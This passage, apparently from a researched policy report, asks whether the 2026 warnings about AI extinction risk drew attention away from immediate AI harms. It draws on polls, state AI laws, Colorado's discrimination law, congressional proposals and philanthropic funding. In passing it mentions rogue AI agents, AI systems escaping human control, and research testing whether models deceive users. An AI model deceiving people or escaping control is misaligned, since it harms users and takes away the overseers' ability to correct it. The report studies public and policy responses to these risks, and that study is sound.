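The third row comes from the online magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 voters. The three polls from before the warnings differ by up to about 28 points, more than the gap between the October 2025 poll and either poll from September 2026. Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest partly because of its wording. A person can be somewhat concerned that a future system "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it very improbable.

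Comparing different polls can also make worry seem to have fallen. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, a month after Coxon's post, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64% (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), but the warnings are very unlikely to have reassured people. Support for halting AI also depends on the options a poll offers. Politico's pollsters found 48% in favour of a pause when the alternative was continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

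### Extinction beside other harms

Polls taken after the warnings can show how people ranked extinction among AI's dangers, but not whether that ranking had changed. After three weeks of news about machines escaping control, Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% picked people and 33% picked autonomous agents, so the news had evidently not stopped most respondents from worrying about other dangers.

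This is a better test than a rating, but the first answer covers more than immediate harms. Someone worried about scams could choose it, and so could someone worried that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills everybody. Without an earlier poll, nobody can tell whether the 33% was, say, 20% in August.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and many were also concerned about jobs. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it.

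Several polls from earlier in 2026 would make good baselines for particular harms:

- In March, YouGov asked about technology in general, and found 84% concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.
- The same month, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.
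- In April, according to Balara (2026), 63% of voters in a Fox News poll thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

Pollsters would learn more about distraction by repeating any of these questions word for word than by asking again about extinction. If concern about misinformation dropped from 84% to 75% while other worries about technology stayed level, the critics would have solid evidence. But a repeat could hardly detect spillover, because these concerns started so high that few people were left to become concerned.

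Asking the same question about priorities repeatedly would be better still. In January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in surveys by Blue Rose Research (2026), although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. In The Argument's poll that summer, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Coxon's post may have raised that figure a good deal. But a higher ranking for "AI" would not show which danger people had in mind, which is the point in dispute.

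General measures of alarm are also of little help, because they don't show which harms people have in mind. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious in the third week of September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry after the week's warnings, but those who had become more worried might have been thinking of superintelligence or of how hard it was to find office work.

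### A disputed starting point

People who want to measure the effect of the September warnings also disagree about how worried the public was beforehand. One forum post reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%, while the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues reports that it held steady at around 60%. A poll showing concern in the sixties after Coxon's post would mean that the news had revived a fading fear if concern had fallen to 36%, but that little had changed if it had stayed around 60%.

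A fall of 31 points is too large to be explained by sampling error. It seems much more likely that the two figures come from different questions than that the public changed its mind that much. No repeated question in these polls shows a shift that large, while polls with different wordings found belief in extinction at anywhere from a quarter to a half of the public within a year.

In October 2025, 63% of respondents to the Yahoo News survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. That result is more consistent with a steady 60% than with 36%, but it can't settle which is right, because people can think something likely without being concerned about it. Neither figure is a safe baseline for the later poll unless the wording, answer options and country match.

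### The data-centre votes

On 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's post, Americans voted on a more concrete issue, the data centres that house the computers on which AI models run. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against the data centres in almost all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

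Voters acted on these immediate harms just after the heaviest extinction coverage so far. If talk of extinction left people unable or unwilling to act on anything else, the opponents should have struggled. People in these towns could still talk about water, though Mollick had worried the day before that people wouldn't be able to talk about anything but death.

The votes are weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Campaigners had to get the measures drafted and onto the ballot in advance, so they did most of the organising before the news that might have distracted them. People were going to the polls for the midterms anyway, and marking one more box takes seconds. Reading a ballot measure also reminds people of the harm it addresses, as the rating questions did in the Zurich experiments. Distraction would be more likely to show in towns where residents might have started a campaign in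 September but didn't, and counts of ballot measures leave those towns out.

Opponents of data centres could also have lost support while winning nearly everywhere. If extinction coverage had cut the vote against a data centre from 70% to 60%, opponents would still have won comfortably. A researcher would need the vote shares, along with results from similar towns that voted before September, to find such a drop. The towns also don't represent the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a developer wants to build and the neighbours are already angry.

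The coverage might even have helped the opponents. Voters had no direct way to vote against superintelligence, but in some towns a voter who was frightened of it after seeing Coxon on television could vote against a data centre that might house it. Her ballot would look the same as that of a neighbour worried about his electricity bill. A survey of voters' reasons would show whether fear of extinction had influenced the local dispute.

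### What else changed that autumn

AI itself was changing while pollsters were asking about it. According to Axios, AI systems had made great advances in autonomy, hacking and AI research over the previous year, and the attack on Hugging Face gave people a reason to worry that had nothing to do with Coxon. Quinnipiac's release introduces its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both the attack and Coxon's warnings. People who became more afraid after hearing about the attack were responding to an event, although they probably learned of it from the same newscasts that carried the warnings.

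The midterm campaign was another influence. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as prominent in major races, so voters were hearing more about an immediate harm in the same weeks as the extinction warnings. If extinction coverage had lowered concern about AI's everyday effects by three points and the campaign had raised it by three, Quinnipiac would have found no change.

Comparing people who followed the extinction story with people who missed it would not solve the problem, because the two groups differed from the start. In YouGov's survey of April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users presumably also read more news about AI, so they would look more worried than others after any burst of coverage, even if it had not affected them.

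A survey that was already under way when the warnings appeared could provide better evidence. Suppose a survey about AI's harms ran from 5 to 12 September and reached 1,000 people before Coxon's post and another 1,000 after it. If the two groups were similar, a gap of more than about four points in concern about fraud would probably be due to the warnings, because AI and the election campaign would have changed little in a week. Interviewing the same people again in November would show whether the effect had lasted until the vote.

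## What governments and funders attended to

Joy Buolamwini complained that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' time, so polls showing steady worry about fraud would not reassure critics like her. She makes this argument in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI* that appears on AIPressRoom. She does not oppose efforts to prevent lethal AI, and suggests that governments adopt the ban on autonomous weapons that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long demanded.

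In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process put too much emphasis on technical safety and catastrophe, although researchers had already documented discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. Many of the people who label data or mine metals for AI live in poorer countries, and an agenda that omits these harms overlooks them.

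Poorer countries might be left out of AI rule-making even if nobody talked about extinction. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, expect rich countries and their corporations to write the rules, leaving the global South as a "legislative periphery" whose needs others define. They blame unequal power, which long predates the extinction warnings.

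The institutional version of the distraction hypothesis is true only if warnings about extinction risk caused governments and funders to give immediate harms less attention than they otherwise would have. The defeat of a bill against biased software is at most evidence that these harms got less attention, not that the warnings were the reason.

### Two events in one week

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption alongside the safety and security of AI systems. The order also covered fraud and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Buolamwini welcomed it as comprehensive.

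Two days later the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers: misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in what they can do, and loss of control over them. The fourth covered everything else, including threats to democracy, human rights and equality.

The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national laws could better address those problems. This makes some sense, because a parliament can ban biased hiring software in its own country but can't protect its citizens from a runaway system built abroad. The argument is weaker for the harms that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe, which can also cross borders. If an American company underpays data workers in Nairobi, American law may not protect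 them, and Kenya's government may hesitate to confront a large foreign employer.

The summit is better evidence of distraction than the order, but it was two days of talks, whereas the order gave federal agencies instructions and deadlines. The summit's agenda also did not last. When France hosted the third summit in February 2025, its themes included the future of work and AI in the public interest.

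In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely within ten years. It said ministers should keep watching for one without being distracted from nearer, more limited risks or from the economic opportunities. It therefore agreed only partly with the critics, since it also feared that Britain would miss out on the AI boom.

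A year later ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included fraud and child abuse images. Dropping bias looks like the narrowing the critics had predicted, but the new team added some other immediate harms to the institute's work.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. This ended both the provisions on discrimination and those on the most powerful models, so he did not give up one set to keep the other.

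Some international bodies hardly took up the existential-risk narrative. In *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) analysed eight documents in which the World Health Organization tried to anticipate future technologies. Talk of superhuman or existentially dangerous AI was rare and confined to introductions, where it made the exercise sound urgent. The rest of the text dealt with problems such as poor data, bias and weak infrastructure. However, six of the eight documents date from 2021 or 2022, before the extinction warnings, and the latest is about 3D bioprinting, so they are better evidence of the organisation's earlier concerns than of its reaction to the warnings.

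### Counting laws in the American states

Most new American AI law comes from the states. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites counts by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* uses a broader definition and finds 1,208 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. States enacted 144 of them:

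| State AI laws enacted in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Impose duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 20% |
| Impose no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 27 | 19% |
| Impose duties on public bodies only | 22 | 15% |

Only two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were laws on the safety of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither is purely about extinction. Under SB 53, an incident is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

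A count of laws is only a rough measure of legislators' attention. A law creating a study group counts as much as one that companies fought over for months, and failed bills, which also took time, are left out. One frontier bill may have taken up more hearings than a dozen bills on deepfakes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 210 bills from that year that could affect private companies. Of these, 2.9% concerned frontier models and 5.4% AI safety, compared with 11.7% for automated or high-risk decisions and 9.6% for employment.

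These shares suggest that neglect was not why bills on biased or unaccountable software failed. If the shares apply to the 210 bills, legislators introduced about 25 on automated or high-risk decisions and about six on frontier models. Two frontier bills became law, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, no state passed a broad law on high-risk decisions.

Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). Babwah Brennen found that 109 had become law by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 (*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). The table compares frontier safety with three other subjects.

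| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | California and New York passed laws | Illinois passed SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 laws | 14 laws by 1 July |
| Data centres | 27 laws by 1 July | 28 laws by 1 July |
| Broad protection against biased software | Colorado delayed its law | Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one |

States legislated on several immediate AI harms, which suggests that existential risk was not crowding out such harms in general. They passed seven times as many laws on companion chatbots as in the year before, and at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. For the first time, both Republican and Democratic states put restrictions on data centres. The exception is discrimination, where Babwah Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection.

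Bills on AI at work have had mixed success. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 and then vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from leaving dismissals entirely to software. These two decisions could be cited as evidence of distraction, although Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots that autumn, and the legislature passed a new version of the employment bill in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other state has such a ban. New York's Senate passed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination months after the governor had signed the final version of the RAISE Act.

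### Why Colorado weakened its law

Supporters of broad protection had hoped other states would copy Colorado's 2024 law, which covered software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. For example, the companies that made and used a landlord's tenant-screening program would have had to assess the program for discrimination and take reasonable care to prevent any. Under the replacement, SB 189, their main duty is to tell a rejected applicant about the program and how it affected the decision.

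Legislators had already delayed Colorado's AI law to 30 June 2026 when President Trump attacked it in an executive order in December 2025. The order singled out Colorado for banning "algorithmic discrimination", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state. The suit cited the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department asked to join it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

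Businesses had also complained about the cost. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, says that the new law followed several years of negotiation and that many in the technology industry thought the old one would drive companies out of the state. Polis was receptive to such arguments. He had at first supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). The replacement passed with broad support from both parties.

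Concern about extinction isn't needed to explain this history, and the dates don't suggest that it distracted lawmakers. Colorado passed its law a year after the warnings of spring 2023 and replaced it four months before those of September 2026. If bursts of extinction coverage pushed discrimination off the agenda, the first law should have struggled in 2024 and the setbacks should have come soon after a burst. Nor were the federal officials who attacked the law trying to put frontier safety first, since the Trump administration had consistently opposed state laws on that too.

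A critic might still find the lawsuit revealing. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, and three years later his company challenged a discrimination law in court. OpenAI, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement, endorsed the Illinois frontier law after opposing similar bills elsewhere. This is close to what critics alleged in 2023, that companies welcomed rules on future machines while resisting rules on present products.

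But the companies may prefer rules that are cheap to follow. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which the largest developers can produce with staff they already have. These laws also apply to very few companies, whereas Colorado's law applied to employers, landlords and lenders as well as software firms, so it had many more potential opponents. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a technology trade association objects to broad definitions, liability and rules that differ from state to state. It would presumably have the same objections if nobody had warned of extinction.

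### What federal pressure explains

Trump's December order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. It said federal officials should not override state laws on child safety or data centres. Those became two of the busiest subjects of 2026, which suggests states moved towards the laws they were least likely to have to defend in court.

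Babwah Brennen looked for more direct evidence that the threat had worked. Only 29 states had enacted AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. If states were afraid of losing money, those with the most broadband funding should have been the most cautious. The averages fit this prediction, with $742 million at stake in states that had enacted AI laws and $921 million in the others. But much of the difference was due to California, which had not yet acted. If California is counted among the states with new laws, their average rises to $874 million and the average for the others falls to $780 million, which reverses the pattern. Party control made little difference, since 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws, compared with 69% of those under Democratic control.

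Federal pressure explains the fate of Colorado's law well, but the wider effect of that pressure is uncertain. Legislators had other reasons to act on chatbots and data centres, including the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and rising electricity bills. These subjects may also have taken time from discrimination, in which case some immediate harms would have crowded out another.

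### The White House and Congress in autumn 2026

Extreme risks clearly gained official attention after the second wave of warnings. Pressure was already building inside the industry in July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

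In December Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Until then, nobody can tell whether the auditors will check for biased decisions as well as for AI systems that escape human control.

AI company leaders kept asking for more controls on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Meredith Whittaker had voiced much the same suspicion in 2023.

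By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

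Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, carry out evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

These proposals could take up committee time that might have gone to immediate harms. In other ways, they threaten work on those harms less than earlier federal plans did. The moratorium that Republican senators proposed in 2025 would have blocked state laws on many subjects, including discrimination, but none of the three new proposals would override stronger state laws. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might also help people whom AI agents are already harming.

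Congress passed only one AI law between 2023 and 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026). The Act concerns an immediate harm, and since May 2026 it has required online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours.

State records cannot yet show what effect the September warnings had, because most legislatures had finished work by July and California's had passed its bills by the end of August. Researchers will have a better test in 2027, when they can compare that year's bills with those introduced in 2025 and 2026. The critics will have the evidence that Colorado doesn't provide if the share of bills on frontier models jumps, the number on hiring, housing and insurance falls, and no court case or federal threat explains the fall.

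### Where the money went

Foundations that care about immediate harms have promised more money since the first wave of warnings, when ten of them pledged over $200 million. In October 2025, a group of ten announced a five-year, $500 million programme covering work, democracy, education, security and the arts (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The first awards came in 2026, and MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* mentions policy research, journalism and help for local communities that want a say over AI.

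Funding for existential risk seems to have grown faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The running total on Longview's website then rose by $177 million in six months, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If that pace continued, it would amount to $354 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, planned to donate $100 million in 2026.

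The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned to give $20–40 million and gave $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* classifies 86% of that, or about $29 million, as AI. The analyst looked quickly at the websites of 89 organisations and assigned each organisation to one or two causes.

These figures give a rough idea of the shares in 2026. With the middle of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's range, the three safety funders come to:

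354 + 100 + 30 = $484 million

Humanity AI's yearly average of $100 million would then be:

100 / (100 + 484) ≈ 17%

Of the money that had moved by June, $18 million came from Humanity AI and $177 million from Longview, which puts Humanity AI's share at about 9%. Both percentages are uncertain. Longview may not have kept up its pace, and the other two funders' plans may include causes besides AI. Humanity AI's members also make their own grants, while its programme includes arts projects that have little to do with harm. The total leaves out Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a very large funder of AI safety that does not publish all its grants. Including it would lower the share for immediate harms.

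Some work labelled "AI safety" addresses more than extinction risk. A grant to test whether models deceive their users could help prevent an AI takeover and also protect a pensioner from a dishonest sales chatbot. Sorting grants by what the researchers do, instead of by who funded them, might show a smaller gap between funding for extinction risk and funding for other harms.

Even so, funding for work on immediate harms appears to have risen while its share fell. The falling share would bother Buolamwini less if the two causes had different donors, and they largely do. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute nearly a decade before it published the pause letter. If he had never heard of extinction risk, he might have given the money to another cause or kept it, but nothing suggests he would have spent it on preventing wrongful arrests. The foundations behind Humanity AI have backgrounds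 in labour, education and the arts, and they made their largest pledge after two years of public argument about extinction.

More money for work on extinction risk can still hurt work on other AI harms, even if no donor switches from one to the other. Well-funded safety groups can offer higher salaries to the few people who understand both AI and legislation, and can keep lobbyists in a state capital all year. A tenants' organisation with a one-year grant can't easily do the same. A researcher could check whether this is happening by tracking where policy staff move between jobs and which groups testify on AI bills.

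The clearest sign of crowding out would be a funder ending its support for a project on biased software and giving the same money to research on runaway AI. These totals show no such transfer, but totals would not normally show one.
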